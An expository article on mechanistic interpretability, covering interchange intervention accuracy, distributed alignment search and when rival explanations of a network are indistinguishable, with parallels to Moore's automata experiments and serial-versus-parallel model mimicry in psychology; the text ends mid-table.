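# When rival mechanistic explanations of a neural network cannot be told apart

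## What a mechanistic explanation claims and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A mechanistic explanation consists of a short algorithm and a statement of which parts of the network carry the algorithm's variables. Researchers test an explanation by changing the network's internal activity during a run and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. However, two contradictory explanations can predict the same outputs, and sometimes the same results under those internal changes. Mathematical psychologists face a version of this problem with their models of the human mind.

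### Layers and activations

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer turns the input, a list of numbers, into another list. Each later layer takes the previous layer's list as its input, and the last layer produces a score for each possible answer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, write this as h1 = f0(x), h2 = f1(h1), and so on up to the output. Each position in one of these lists is a neuron, and the number at that position is the neuron's activation on that input. Each function contains weights, which training adjusts to produce the right outputs. In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron, a layer multiplies the incoming list by a grid of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a nonlinear function, such as setting negative values to zero.

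Current language models use a more elaborate design called the transformer. Each layer adds its results to the residual stream, a running list of numbers at each position in the text. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), attention heads mostly move information between positions, and perceptron blocks mostly transform it within each position.

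Anyone who has a network's weights can compute every activation on any input and can overwrite any of them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that in this sense researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about the network. They still lack a description that a person can follow.

### The algorithm and its location

Such a description has two parts, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls the "what" and the "where". The "what" is the high-level algorithm, whose named intermediate results are its variables. In the paper's example of a vision network that recognises rectangles, the algorithm might detect edges, find right angles and then check that there are four of them. The "where" maps this algorithm onto the network by specifying which neurons represent the edges, which represent the right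 angles, and which ranges of activation mean "yes" or "no".

The mapping is as much a part of the claim as the algorithm. Two researchers who agree on the rectangle procedure but place the right-angle step in different neurons disagree about the mechanism, and they will predict different effects from overwriting those neurons. A good mapping should also be consistent, meaning that running part of the network and then translating its activations into the algorithm's variables should give the same values as translating first and then running the algorithm.

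Researchers reach an explanation by one of two routes. Some first search for a circuit, a subgraph of the network's components and connections that produces the behaviour by itself, and then try to interpret what its components compute. Méloux and colleagues measure a circuit's error as the share of inputs on which the circuit alone and the full network give different answers. Barez and colleagues describe an automated method that starts at the output and works backwards, disturbing one connection at a time and deleting it if the output changes by less than a set threshold.

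Others start with an algorithm that would solve the task, then search the network for activity that behaves like the algorithm's variables. The weak point is the list of candidate algorithms, which researchers have mostly drawn up by hand. Méloux and colleagues know of no systematic way to choose which algorithms to try, so one that nobody thought of is never tested.

### Changing activity during a run

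Both routes depend on interventions, deliberate changes to internal activity while the network processes an input. The crudest is ablation, the counterpart of a lesion study in neuroscience. The researcher replaces a component's activations with zeros, with their average over many inputs, or with noise. If this impairs the behaviour, the component was necessary for it. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, the researcher disables everything outside it and checks whether the behaviour survives. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit usually explains 60–80% of behavioural variance and is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once.

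Ablation can show that a component matters, but it reveals little about what the component does. Suppose one hypothesis is that a group of neurons stores the first object in a list, and another is that it stores whether the first two objects are equal. Zeroing the neurons would hurt performance under either hypothesis.

Activation patching is more informative. The researcher runs the network on one input, records the activity of some component, and pastes it into a run on a different input. A finer variant, path patching, changes only what travels along a single connection. An interchange intervention is a patch of this kind with a prediction attached. The input that receives the foreign activity is the base, and the input that supplies it is the source. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm, giving one variable the value it has on the source while the rest of the calculation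 proceeds from the base. The algorithm is short and fully known, so its output after the swap is available before anyone touches the network. (Usage varies. *Causal Abstraction* treats "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, while Barez and colleagues also count replacement by zeros or averages as patching.)

### One swap, worked by hand

The standard small test case is hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, and the task is to decide whether the two pairs have the same relation:

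y = ((x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4))

The output is true if both pairs match or neither does, and false otherwise. The obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, left equality (whether x1 equals x2) and right equality (whether x3 equals x4), and then compares them.

In the base input (A, A, B, B), both pairs match, and in the source input (A, B, C, D), neither does. The output is true for both. The intervention replaces the base's value of left equality with the source's.

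| Run of the algorithm | Left equality | Right equality | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (A, A, B, B) | true | true | true |
| Source (A, B, C, D) | false | false | true |
| Base, with left equality from the source | false | true | false |

The algorithm predicts false, an output that neither input gives on its own. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the network by recording the activity of the neurons that supposedly represent left equality during the source run and copying it into the base run.

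Suppose the network's output turns false as well. On this pair, those neurons act as if they carried left equality. They cannot simply be carrying the network's final answer, because that answer was true in both runs. The result also doesn't fit the hypothesis that they carry the identity of x1, since x1 is A in both inputs and the swap would change nothing. With (C, D, A, B) as the source, the same result would not count against the x1 hypothesis, because replacing x1 with C also breaks the match on the left, so both hypotheses predict false. Since there are only two possible outputs, a wrong hypothesis will often match by chance, so a single success is weak evidence.

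If the output instead stays true, something in the explanation is wrong, but the result does not show what. The network may run a different algorithm, or it may run the proposed one but store left equality somewhere else.

### From single swaps to a score

The usual remedy for thin evidence is to make many swaps and count. Let V be a variable of the algorithm A, and H the part of the network N to which the mapping assigns it. For a base b and a source s, let match(b, s) be 1 if N, run on b with H set to its value on s, gives the same output as A, run on b with V set to its value on s. Otherwise let it be 0. With n possible inputs, the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is

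IIA = (1/n²) × Σ match(b, s), summed over all n² pairs of b and s.

If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the effect of every intervention on the algorithm matches the effect of the corresponding intervention on the network. An IIA below 1 measures how far the network falls short of this, at least for interventions that paste in activity the network produces on some real input.

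Correct outputs do not guarantee a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny network with two true-or-false inputs. The network is right on all four input combinations, yet its IIA is 81.25%. There are two variables and sixteen ordered pairs of inputs for each, which makes 32 swaps, and six of them give the wrong output. Further training on the swaps raised the IIA to 100% without changing the four ordinary outputs, so those outputs alone could not distinguish the network before this training from the network after it.

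The number of possible swaps grows quickly with the number of inputs and the number of variables swapped. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a hierarchical equality network by hand so that it runs the two-equality algorithm. With only three kinds of object, there are 81 inputs, which makes 6,561 base and source pairs for swapping one variable and 531,441 combinations for swapping both from separate sources. They confirm in code that the network and the algorithm always agree. For anything larger, researchers draw a random sample of pairs.

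### Searching for the variables

In a trained network, we don't know in advance which neurons represent left equality, and there may be no neurons dedicated to it. Many neurons help represent several things at once, so a variable may be spread over a whole layer. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows the consequence in a network small enough to check with a calculator.

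The network computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its weights rotate the input, a point in the plane, by 20 degrees, and the coordinates of the rotated point are the activations of two hidden neurons. The output is the sum of the two activations minus 1.8, and a positive output means true. On the input (0, 1), the activations are −0.34 and 0.94, and the output is −1.2, which means false. On (1, 1), the activations are 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is 0.08, which means true.

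If the first hidden neuron carries p, pasting its value from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) should turn the answer to true. But the sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the output is −0.26, so the answer stays false and this explanation fails.

But if the researcher first rotates the hidden activity back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are p and q. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28, and the answer is true, as predicted. The algorithm was right, and the earlier test failed because the mapping used the wrong coordinates.

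The rotation is an example of an alignment map, an invertible function that re-describes a layer's activity so that separate coordinates can stand for separate variables. To swap a variable, the researcher applies the map to the base and source activity, replaces the base coordinates assigned to that variable with the source coordinates, and uses the inverse to convert the result back into layer activity. The network then runs from that layer onward. Coordinates that belong to no variable keep their base values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats these as a leftover subspace for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour.

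Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced with this example, finds the map by gradient descent, the same procedure of small corrections that trains networks. The researcher picks a layer and a number of coordinates for each variable, then generates many bases and sources, along with the outputs that the algorithm predicts after each swap. The search starts from some rotation, performs the swaps in the network, measures how far the outputs are from the predictions, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the difference. The network and the algorithm stay fixed. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a later version that also learns how many coordinates each variable needs, which researchers had previously found by trial and error.

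The definition allows any invertible function that gradient descent can learn, but Geiger and colleagues cite efficiency as their reason for using only rotations (strictly, orthogonal matrices, which may also reflect). This restriction also assumes that networks store variables along straight directions in activation space. The restriction matters because Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm to any network that solves the task.

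With rotations, the method can reject hypotheses that are consistent with the network's behaviour. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer perceptron on hierarchical equality until it made no errors, then compared three algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, the two-equality algorithm reached an IIA of 1.00, compared with 0.60 in a search over groups of individual neurons. An algorithm whose only variable is the identity of x1 stayed near 0.50, which is about chance. A third, which stores left equality and leaves everything else to the final step, reached 0.99 in a wider network. This is compatible with the first result because the third algorithm is the two-equality algorithm with one variable left out. The scores were computed on the same pairs used to fit the rotation, which could have inflated them, but Sutter and colleagues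 found a similar pattern on fresh pairs.

In the second experiment in the same work, Geiger and colleagues used BERT, an early transformer language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. The search found a set of coordinates that passed as a record of whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal", with an IIA of 1.00. But a further rotation inside those coordinates split them into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 0.98, so they stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

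In that example, a closer look replaced one explanation with a more detailed one. Méloux and colleagues have found harder cases, in networks small enough to search exhaustively, where two equally detailed but incompatible explanations both score 1. If an explanation passes every test researchers give it, could an incompatible one pass them too?

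## What it means for two explanations to be indistinguishable

Whether an incompatible explanation can pass the same tests depends on which rivals the researcher considers, which tests are available and what the researcher records. Statisticians treat this as a question of identifiability. Suppose a researcher fits the line y = (p + q)x to some data. The data determine the sum p + q, but more data of the same kind will never determine p. The researcher can still determine p if theory fixes q at 2, because this narrows the set of hypotheses. A new experiment in which q has no effect would also determine p, as would measuring px separately.

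### Hypotheses, experiments and measurements

Whether a mechanistic explanation can be identified depends on the class of hypotheses considered, the set of experiments and the measurement recorded in each experiment. Two hypotheses are indistinguishable if they predict the same measurement in every experiment in the set. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call a group of such hypotheses an equivalence class. They want researchers to state which class their evidence supports, because the evidence often can't single out one hypothesis.

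They illustrate why the experiments matter with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but testing them with a magnet does. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know whether some activity in a language model represents a text's sentiment or its topic needs texts in which one changes without the other. If every cheerful text in the data is about holidays, the two hypotheses fit the data equally well.

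Whether two explanations can be told apart also depends on the type of experiment. Suppose the activity in some layer predicts whether a chatbot will refuse a request. That activity may cause the refusal, or an earlier layer may encode some other concept that drives both. Researchers can't distinguish these hypotheses by observation alone, but they can by overwriting the activity and checking whether refusals change. Even if they do change, Joshi and colleagues accept only that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism.

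Interchange intervention accuracy counts only the network's final answer. Two hypotheses might both predict that a swap leaves the answer at "true", while one also predicts a sharp fall in the score for "true". Researchers who record only answers would miss this difference.

More experiments and finer measurements can only split an equivalence class of explanations, while considering more hypotheses can only add members to it. A claim that only one explanation fits can therefore be refuted without new data if someone thinks of another algorithm that also fits.

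### The same outputs on all inputs

The weakest form of indistinguishability is agreement on outputs. The exclusive-or function, XOR, takes two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Here are two algorithms for it:

Algorithm A: (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

Algorithm B: (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b)

Each has two intermediate variables.

| Input (a, b) | A's first: a OR b | A's second: a AND b | B's first: a AND NOT b | B's second: NOT a AND b | Output of both |
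|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Those are all the inputs there are, so input and output data can never favour A or B.

Larger tasks can be solved in more varied ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the correct sequence. The other two count, using the fact that a list with a missing number must contain a duplicate. Sun and Toneva built each procedure into a transformer by hand and generated 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate.

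The networks' internal activity did separate the procedures. Sun and Toneva's score compares networks running two procedures. It is near 1 when networks resemble those running the other procedure as much as those running their own, and near 0 when they always resemble those running their own more closely. Networks with the same procedure scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 among the four sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

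### The same results under a stated set of interventions

Two explanations are interventionally equivalent if they agree on every result in a stated set of interventions. To test A against B this way, suppose that both hypotheses place their second variable in the same group of neurons. The researcher copies the activity of those neurons from a source run into a base run. If A is right, the output should be

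(a OR b, from the base) AND NOT (a AND b, from the source).

If B is right, it should be

(a AND NOT b, from the base) OR (NOT a AND b, from the source).

Four possible bases and four possible sources make 16 pairs. Each cell below shows A's prediction, then B's, with disagreements in bold.

| | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 0) | 0 / 0 | **0 / 1** | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
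| Base (0, 1) | **1 / 0** | 1 / 1 | **1 / 0** | 0 / 0 |
| Base (1, 0) | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | **0 / 1** |
| Base (1, 1) | **1 / 0** | 1 / 1 | **1 / 0** | 0 / 0 |

When the base is (0, 0) and the source is (0, 1), A and B predict different outputs. Under A, "a OR b" is still 0, so the output is 0 whatever value comes from the source. Under B, the value of "NOT a AND b" from the source is 1, so the output becomes 1. Running the network once on this pair is therefore enough to distinguish A from B.

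Algorithms A and B disagree on six of the sixteen pairs and agree on ten. In four of those ten, the base and source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing. Of the twelve swaps between different inputs, half distinguish A from B.

Whether A and B can be told apart depends on the set of interventions. If the researcher always uses (0, 1) as the source and never uses (0, 0) as the base, A and B agree every time. They also agree on all 16 pairs if the researcher swaps both variables together from one source, because each algorithm then returns the ordinary answer for that source. Calling two explanations interventionally equivalent therefore means little without naming the interventions.

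### The same results under every possible intervention

An interchange intervention inserts only values that some input produces. Sutter and colleagues call such tests input-restricted and distinguish them from stronger tests, in which the researcher may set the algorithm's variables to any value.

Two explanations can agree on every interchange intervention and still differ on other interventions, as two more algorithms for XOR show. Algorithm C adds a and b and outputs 1 if the sum is exactly 1. Algorithm D adds them and outputs 1 if the sum is odd. The sum is always 0, 1 or 2, so every interchange intervention on it gives the same result under both. But if a neuron's activation equals the sum, a researcher can also set the activation to 3, a value no input produces. The network should then output 0 if it implements C and 1 if it implements D.

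It is debatable whether this difference is part of the mechanism. The network never reaches a sum of 3 by itself, so the difference may not matter for explaining its behaviour on real inputs, but it matters for predicting the effects of artificial edits.

Two algorithms are the same algorithm under different names if they have the same variables at the same sites and agree on the value of every variable after every possible setting of those variables. If the researcher records only the final output, however, two algorithms that always agree on it can still differ slightly. For example, a variable in one might distinguish two cases that the last step treats alike.

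### When each hypothesis has its own site

The XOR table is based on the assumption that A's and B's second variables are in the same neurons. If these variables can be in different neurons, A and B can both pass every test, and it is easy to build a network where they do.

Let the first stage compute three values:

P = a AND NOT b

Q = NOT a AND b

R = a AND b

The second stage computes two values from these:

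U = P OR Q OR R

W = R AND NOT P AND NOT Q

The output is U AND NOT W. On all four inputs, U equals "a OR b" and W equals "a AND b", so swapping W gives exactly what explanation A predicts on all 16 pairs. "U AND NOT W" also reduces to "P OR Q" for any values of P, Q and R, including combinations that no input produces, so swapping Q gives exactly what explanation B predicts on all 16 pairs.

In the table, A and B make different predictions for the base (0, 0) and the source (0, 1). Swapping W leaves the output at 0, as A predicts, and swapping Q changes it to 1, as B predicts. These results don't contradict each other because the swaps are made in different parts of the network. Both explanations have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, and swaps of their first variables also succeed.

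This network is contrived, but Méloux and colleagues found the same situation in a small network they had trained on XOR, where two candidate algorithms each had at least one perfect mapping. They attribute part of the problem to IIA, which in its usual form checks only the neurons included in the explanation. The full theory of causal abstraction requires an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify causally whatever it leaves out. In the constructed network, A omits the stage containing Q and B omits the stage containing W, but neither omission lowers the IIA score.

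### Nearly the same results on the tests actually run

In practice, two hypotheses are hard to tell apart if they make the same prediction on almost all the tests that researchers run.

Let a test t consist of a base, a source and a site to swap, drawn from some test distribution. Let A(t) and B(t) be the outputs that the two hypotheses predict. Their disagreement rate is

d = P(A(t) ≠ B(t)).

Researchers can calculate d before they touch the network, because it depends only on the two algorithms and the choice of tests.

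The disagreement rate limits how far apart the two scores can be. On a test where the predictions agree, the network's output matches both or neither, so the test contributes equally to both scores. This leaves

IIA(A) − IIA(B) = P(only A matches) − P(only B matches).

Only one hypothesis can match when the predictions differ, so the two probabilities on the right add up to at most d. Therefore

|IIA(A) − IIA(B)| ≤ d.

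In the XOR table, with all 16 pairs equally likely, d is 6/16, or 0.375. If the network implements A with its second variable at the shared site, A scores 1 and B scores 10/16, or 0.625. The gap between the scores equals d, the largest gap the bound allows.

If only 2% of the tests separate two rival explanations and the true one scores 1.00, the false one will score at least 0.98. A gap of 0.02 is easy to dismiss because scores can vary by more than that for other reasons. In Geiger and colleagues' hierarchical equality networks, the first-layer score of the two-equality algorithm ranged from 0.88 to 1.00, depending only on the width of the network and the number of coordinates swapped.

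The disagreement rate d also limits how well both hypotheses can do. When they disagree on a test, at least one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least d. If two rivals both score 0.97 on the same tests, they disagree on at most 6% of those tests, and the high scores provide little evidence about which is right.

Equal scores do not imply a small d, however. Two hypotheses could each score 0.8 while disagreeing on 40% of the tests, if each is right on half of the disagreements. Looking at those tests separately would show that each hypothesis fails where the other succeeds, which the averages alone would hide.

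All of this assumes that both hypotheses are tested with the same swap at the same site. In the network with P, Q and R, both hypotheses scored 1 even though their predictions differ on six of the 16 pairs. Distributed alignment search fits a separate rotation for each algorithm, so it usually scores rival algorithms at different sites, and the bounds do not apply to their scores.

### A variable that only one hypothesis includes

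Two explanations can differ even when their disagreement rate is zero. For example, the left-only algorithm for hierarchical equality lacks the two-equality algorithm's variable for right equality.

Suppose the researcher swaps left equality from a source into a base. The two-equality algorithm compares that value with the base's stored right equality, while the left-only algorithm compares it with whether x3 equals x4 in the base. Right equality is whether x3 equals x4, so both algorithms make the same prediction for every base and source. That is why both could score almost perfectly in the wider of Geiger and colleagues' networks.

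The two explanations differ on whether the network separately records whether the right pair matches. If it does, swapping that record from the source (A, B, C, D) into the base (A, A, B, B) should change the output to false, since the left pair still matches but the right pair now counts as different. The left-only algorithm has no corresponding variable to swap.

Whether a successful swap would refute the left-only algorithm depends on how we read that algorithm. Sutter and colleagues define it so that the right-hand comparison and the final comparison happen in a single step. On that reading, the network should contain no intermediate record of right equality, and finding one would count against the algorithm. But we could also read it as a partial description that leaves open what happens to x3 and x4. It is then the two-equality algorithm described in less detail, and both can be true.

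Finding a site for right equality would settle the question in favour of the two-equality algorithm, but not finding one would be weaker evidence against it, since the search may have covered the wrong layer or allowed too few kinds of alignment map.

### Moore's experiments on machines

In 1956, the mathematician Edward F. Moore found a similar asymmetry in finite state machines, which are much simpler than neural networks. Such a machine is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step, it emits an output that depends on its current state, receives an input symbol, and moves to a next state determined by the current state and the symbol. The experimenter chooses the inputs and sees the outputs but cannot see the state. For this experimenter, two states differ only if some sequence of inputs would produce different outputs from them.

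The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, experiments with* gives a limit on how long that sequence has to be. If a machine has n states and every two of them differ in this sense, an experiment of n − 1 steps can tell any two apart, and no smaller number works for all machines.

With one step, the experimenter can separate states that emit different outputs, which gives at least two groups. If allowing another step splits no group, then on any input the members of each group move to states that again share a group, so longer experiments cannot split them either. Until that happens, each additional step adds at least one group. Since there are only n states, the splitting must finish by step n − 1.

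A row of four states shows why fewer steps may not be enough. At each step, the machine emits its current state's output and then moves one state to the right, or stays put if it is in the last state. The last state emits 1 and the others emit 0. Starting from the first state, the outputs are 0, 0, 0, 1. Starting from the second, they are 0, 0, 1, 1. They first differ at the third step, which is n − 1 for n = 4.

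Moore's other result concerns a machine about which the experimenter knows nothing in advance. However many runs the experimenter has made, other machines exist that would have given the same results but that a further experiment could tell apart from the real one. If the longest run so far lasted k steps, one such machine is the original with extra states that count steps, so that its outputs are unchanged up to step k and reversed afterwards.

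Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, concludes from Moore's theorem that finite observations can set a lower limit on the number of states a system has, but never an upper limit, because they cannot rule out additional states. Fields adds that researchers can still build models and use them to plan experiments, as long as they don't assume that a model is complete.

Moore's two results fit together once we fix the class of hypotheses. Suppose the experimenter can restart the machine at will and knows that it has at most n states. We can treat any two candidates as halves of one machine with up to 2n states. If the two ever behave differently when run from their starting states, they do so within 2n − 1 steps, and there are only finitely many input sequences of that length to try. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics reports that without the limit on size, no algorithm can identify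 every machine, though a large share can still be identified.

Interpretability researchers have an advantage over Moore's experimenter because they know the size of the network and can read every activation. But they usually test an explanation on only a sample of bases and sources. Successful swaps are evidence that the network uses the variables in the explanation, but they don't show that it uses no others. Another mechanism could take over on inputs outside the sample, just as the outputs reverse after step k.

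### Rivals, rewordings and levels of detail

Explanations that look different are not always rivals. In Algorithm A, for example, we could define the second variable as "NOT (a AND b)" and adjust the final step, which would change only our label for the activity. Two explanations are notational variants if relabelling the values of the variables, without moving any variable to other neurons, turns one into the other. No intervention can separate notational variants, because a swap copies the same activity whatever we call it.

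Méloux and colleagues list four formulas that passed their tests in one small XOR network. Two of them are

NOT (a AND b) AND (a OR b)

and

NOT ((a AND b) OR NOT (a OR b)).

The variables in both formulas can correspond to the same two neurons, with the meanings of 0 and 1 reversed from one formula to the other. It would be fair to count such a pair as one explanation rather than two rivals.

Other explanations differ in level of detail. In the BERT experiment, the identities of the two words determine whether one entails the other, so entailment is a coarser description of the same activity than word identity. The two descriptions would conflict only if someone also claimed that the network discards the identities.

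Méloux and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition. They call two explanations incompatible if both cover the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but give different algorithms or different locations for the same algorithm. The part about locations seems too broad. A variable may pass through several layers on its way to the output, and swapping it at any of them could have the predicted effect. "Left equality is in layer 1" and "left equality is in layer 2" conflict only if each means that the variable is in that layer alone.

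It can also be unclear whether two explanations are rivals or rewordings of each other. Physicists can formulate classical mechanics using either a function called the Lagrangian or one called the Hamiltonian, and both versions make the same experimental predictions. Méloux and colleagues cite them as incompatible theories because they posit different underlying entities. But a standard mathematical transformation usually converts one into the other, so one could just as well call them notational variants.

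Sun and Toneva propose counting two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this criterion, the XOR algorithms A and B are different explanations, even though the network with P, Q and R satisfies both. A network with one hidden layer of two neurons, which compute "a OR b" and "a AND b", implements A but not B. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical activity in that layer, so no part of it can carry B's variables, which take different values on those two inputs.

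## Model mimicry in mathematical psychology

Psychologists who model the mind can usually record only what a person saw, what the person answered and how long the answer took. They cannot copy activity from one run of a mental process into another, so models with very different inner workings often fit their data equally well. This is called mimicry, where one model reproduces the predictions of a structurally different model, exactly or nearly. The best-studied case is whether people process several items one at a time or all at once.

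A serial system finishes one item before it starts the next. A parallel system starts all the items together, though it may finish them at different times. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, call the two "shockingly hard to tell apart" by experiment, even though they sound like opposites. This is partly because psychologists have often confused the serial-parallel distinction with three other properties. The stopping rule determines whether the system must finish every item before it responds. Dependency is whether the time spent on one item is related to the time spent on another. Capacity is how much the work slows down as the number of items increases.

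### Straight lines and serial search

In 1966, Saul Sternberg published an experiment in which people memorised a short list and then judged whether a test item was on it. Average reaction time rose by about the same amount with each additional list item, so a graph of time against list length was a straight line. A serial search predicts this because each item adds one more comparison. Townsend (1990) recounts in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* that the result convinced many psychologists that a rising straight line means serial processing and that parallel processing would give a flat one.

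Even a simple parallel system usually takes longer with more items. If comparison times vary and the system has to wait for the slowest, more comparisons make a slow one more likely. Suppose the time for each comparison follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 40 milliseconds, so an unfinished comparison is always equally likely to finish in the next moment, however long it has been running. Such a process is fully described by its rate, here 25 per second. With four independent comparisons running, the rates add up to 100 per second, so the first finishes after 10 milliseconds on average. The second takes a further 13.3 milliseconds, the third another 20 and the last another 40, for a total of 83.3 milliseconds.

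In these parallel models, response times rise with each extra item, but by less each time. Sternberg compared the straight line in his data with the steepest curve these models allow, and rejected the models because the line was steeper. But his argument covers only parallel models with unlimited capacity, in which each comparison runs as fast alongside others as it does alone.

Now suppose the comparisons share a fixed capacity. When four are under way, each runs at a quarter of full speed, and whenever one finishes, the others speed up to use the capacity it has freed. The combined rate stays at 25 comparisons per second, so the next one finishes after 40 milliseconds on average. The table gives the mean time in milliseconds to finish the whole list.

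| Items | Serial | Parallel, unlimited capacity | Parallel, shared capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| 3 | 120 | 73 | 120 |
| 4 | 160 | 83 | 160 |

If the serial comparison times are also exponentially distributed, the serial and shared-capacity models predict the same distribution of reaction times, not just the same means. In both models, the total comparison time is a sum of exponential waits, each with a rate of 25 per second.

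Several psychologists, including Townsend, published parallel models that predicted straight lines within a few years of Sternberg's paper. Townsend concludes that a rising line shows a limit on capacity, whatever the cause of that limit. A flat line is more informative, because an ordinary serial system cannot process extra items in no extra time. Many researchers continued to interpret rising lines as evidence of serial processing, some on grounds of simplicity, which Townsend considers a weak reason.

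### An exact mimic

With two items, one can write out the whole mimic and check it. A parallel system processes items x and y simultaneously and independently, with exponentially distributed durations at rates of 3 per second for x and 1 per second for y.

Until one of them finishes, the combined rate is 4 per second, so the first completion takes a quarter of a second on average. Item x is first with probability 3/4, its share of the combined rate. Because an exponential process that is still running is no closer to finishing than when it started, y then needs another full second on average. If y is first, x needs another third of a second. The mean time to finish both is

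0.25 + 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (1/3) = 1.083 seconds.

A serial system can do the same. It takes x first with probability 0.75 and y first with probability 0.25. It works on the first item at a rate of 4 per second, whichever item that is, and then on the second at a rate of 1 per second if it is y or 3 per second if it is x. Its mean time is given by the same sum.

The agreement extends to every detail of timing. Consider trials on which x finishes at time t and y finishes a further time s later. The probability density of this outcome is

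parallel: 3e^(−3t) × e^(−(t+s)) = 3e^(−4t) × e^(−s)

serial: 0.75 × 4e^(−4t) × e^(−s) = 3e^(−4t) × e^(−s)

In the parallel case, the first factor is the density for x finishing at t, and the second is the density for y finishing at t + s. In the serial case, the factors are the chance of taking x first and the densities for the first and second stages. When y finishes first, both systems give 3e^(−4t) × e^(−3s). Even an experimenter who saw when each item finished on every trial could not tell the two systems apart.

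The serial system looks contrived because it works on y four times as fast when y comes first as when y comes second, and nothing about the task explains the difference. This makes the model less plausible, but no measurement in this experiment bears on that objection.

### Serial models that no parallel model can match

The recipe does not work for every serial model. In parallel models with exponential durations, where the remaining item's rate can change once the other has finished, the first completion occurs at the sum of the two items' rates, whichever item finishes first. The time of the first completion is therefore independent of which item finished.

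Serial models can break this rule. For example, a serial system could choose the order by coin toss and process x at a rate of 4 per second and y at a rate of 2 per second, whether each comes first or second. The first completion would then take 0.25 seconds on average when x is first and 0.5 seconds when y is first. No parallel model in the class can reproduce that difference.

The difference disappears if the experimenter records only the total time. In the serial model, the total is one wait at rate 4 plus one at rate 2, in either order. Two parallel processes that each run at rate 2 produce the same distribution of total times, with a mean of 0.75 seconds, because the first completion comes at their combined rate of 4 and the remaining process continues at 2. A parallel model can therefore match this serial model's total times exactly, but no parallel model can match its full record of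 completions.

Townsend describes the parallel models in some reaction time experiments as a subset of the serial ones. Data from such an experiment can count against every parallel model, but data that support a parallel model can never count against all the serial ones. The subset relation holds between mathematical descriptions, not physical processes, so a machine may be working in parallel even when its times fit a serial formula.

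When experimenters measure accuracy, the class of parallel models is often larger than the class of serial models. If they cut processing short, a parallel system may have several partly processed items, while a serial system, as psychologists normally define it, has at most one.

Experiments that limit viewing time can use accuracy to test serial against parallel processing. Suppose that people see five items together for 200 milliseconds, or one after another for 200 milliseconds each. A serial system has about 40 milliseconds per item in the joint display and 200 in the successive one, so it should be less accurate when the items appear together. An unlimited-capacity parallel system has 200 milliseconds for each item either way, so its accuracy should not differ. Townsend reports that two studies of this type, by Eriksen and Spencer in 1969 and by Shiffrin and Gardner in 1972, supported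 parallel processing. Lower accuracy in the joint display would have been less informative, because a shared-capacity parallel system would also do only a fifth of the work on each item there.

### Slowing one process at a time

A more general way to tell the rival models apart is to slow each of the two processes separately and see how they combine. This requires selective influence, the assumption that a manipulation changes only one hypothesised process or variable. If the items are two lights, for example, dimming one should slow detection of that light but not of the other.

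Each item then comes in a slow version and a fast version, which makes four conditions. Write M_sf for the mean reaction time when x is slow and y is fast, and so on. The mean interaction contrast is

MIC = (M_ss − M_sf) − (M_fs − M_ff).

The first bracket is the delay caused by slowing y when x is slow, and the second is the delay caused by slowing y when x is fast.

Suppose durations are again exponential, with a slow rate of 1 per second and a fast rate of 2 per second. A serial system that must finish both items takes, on average, the sum of their mean durations, which are 1 second for a slow item and 0.5 seconds for a fast one. In a parallel system with rates u and v, the first completion occurs after an average of 1/(u + v) seconds. The second occurs after an average of 1/u + 1/v − 1/(u + v) seconds from the start, because adding the two mean durations counts twice the period when both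 processes are running.

| System | M_ss | M_sf | M_fs | M_ff | MIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
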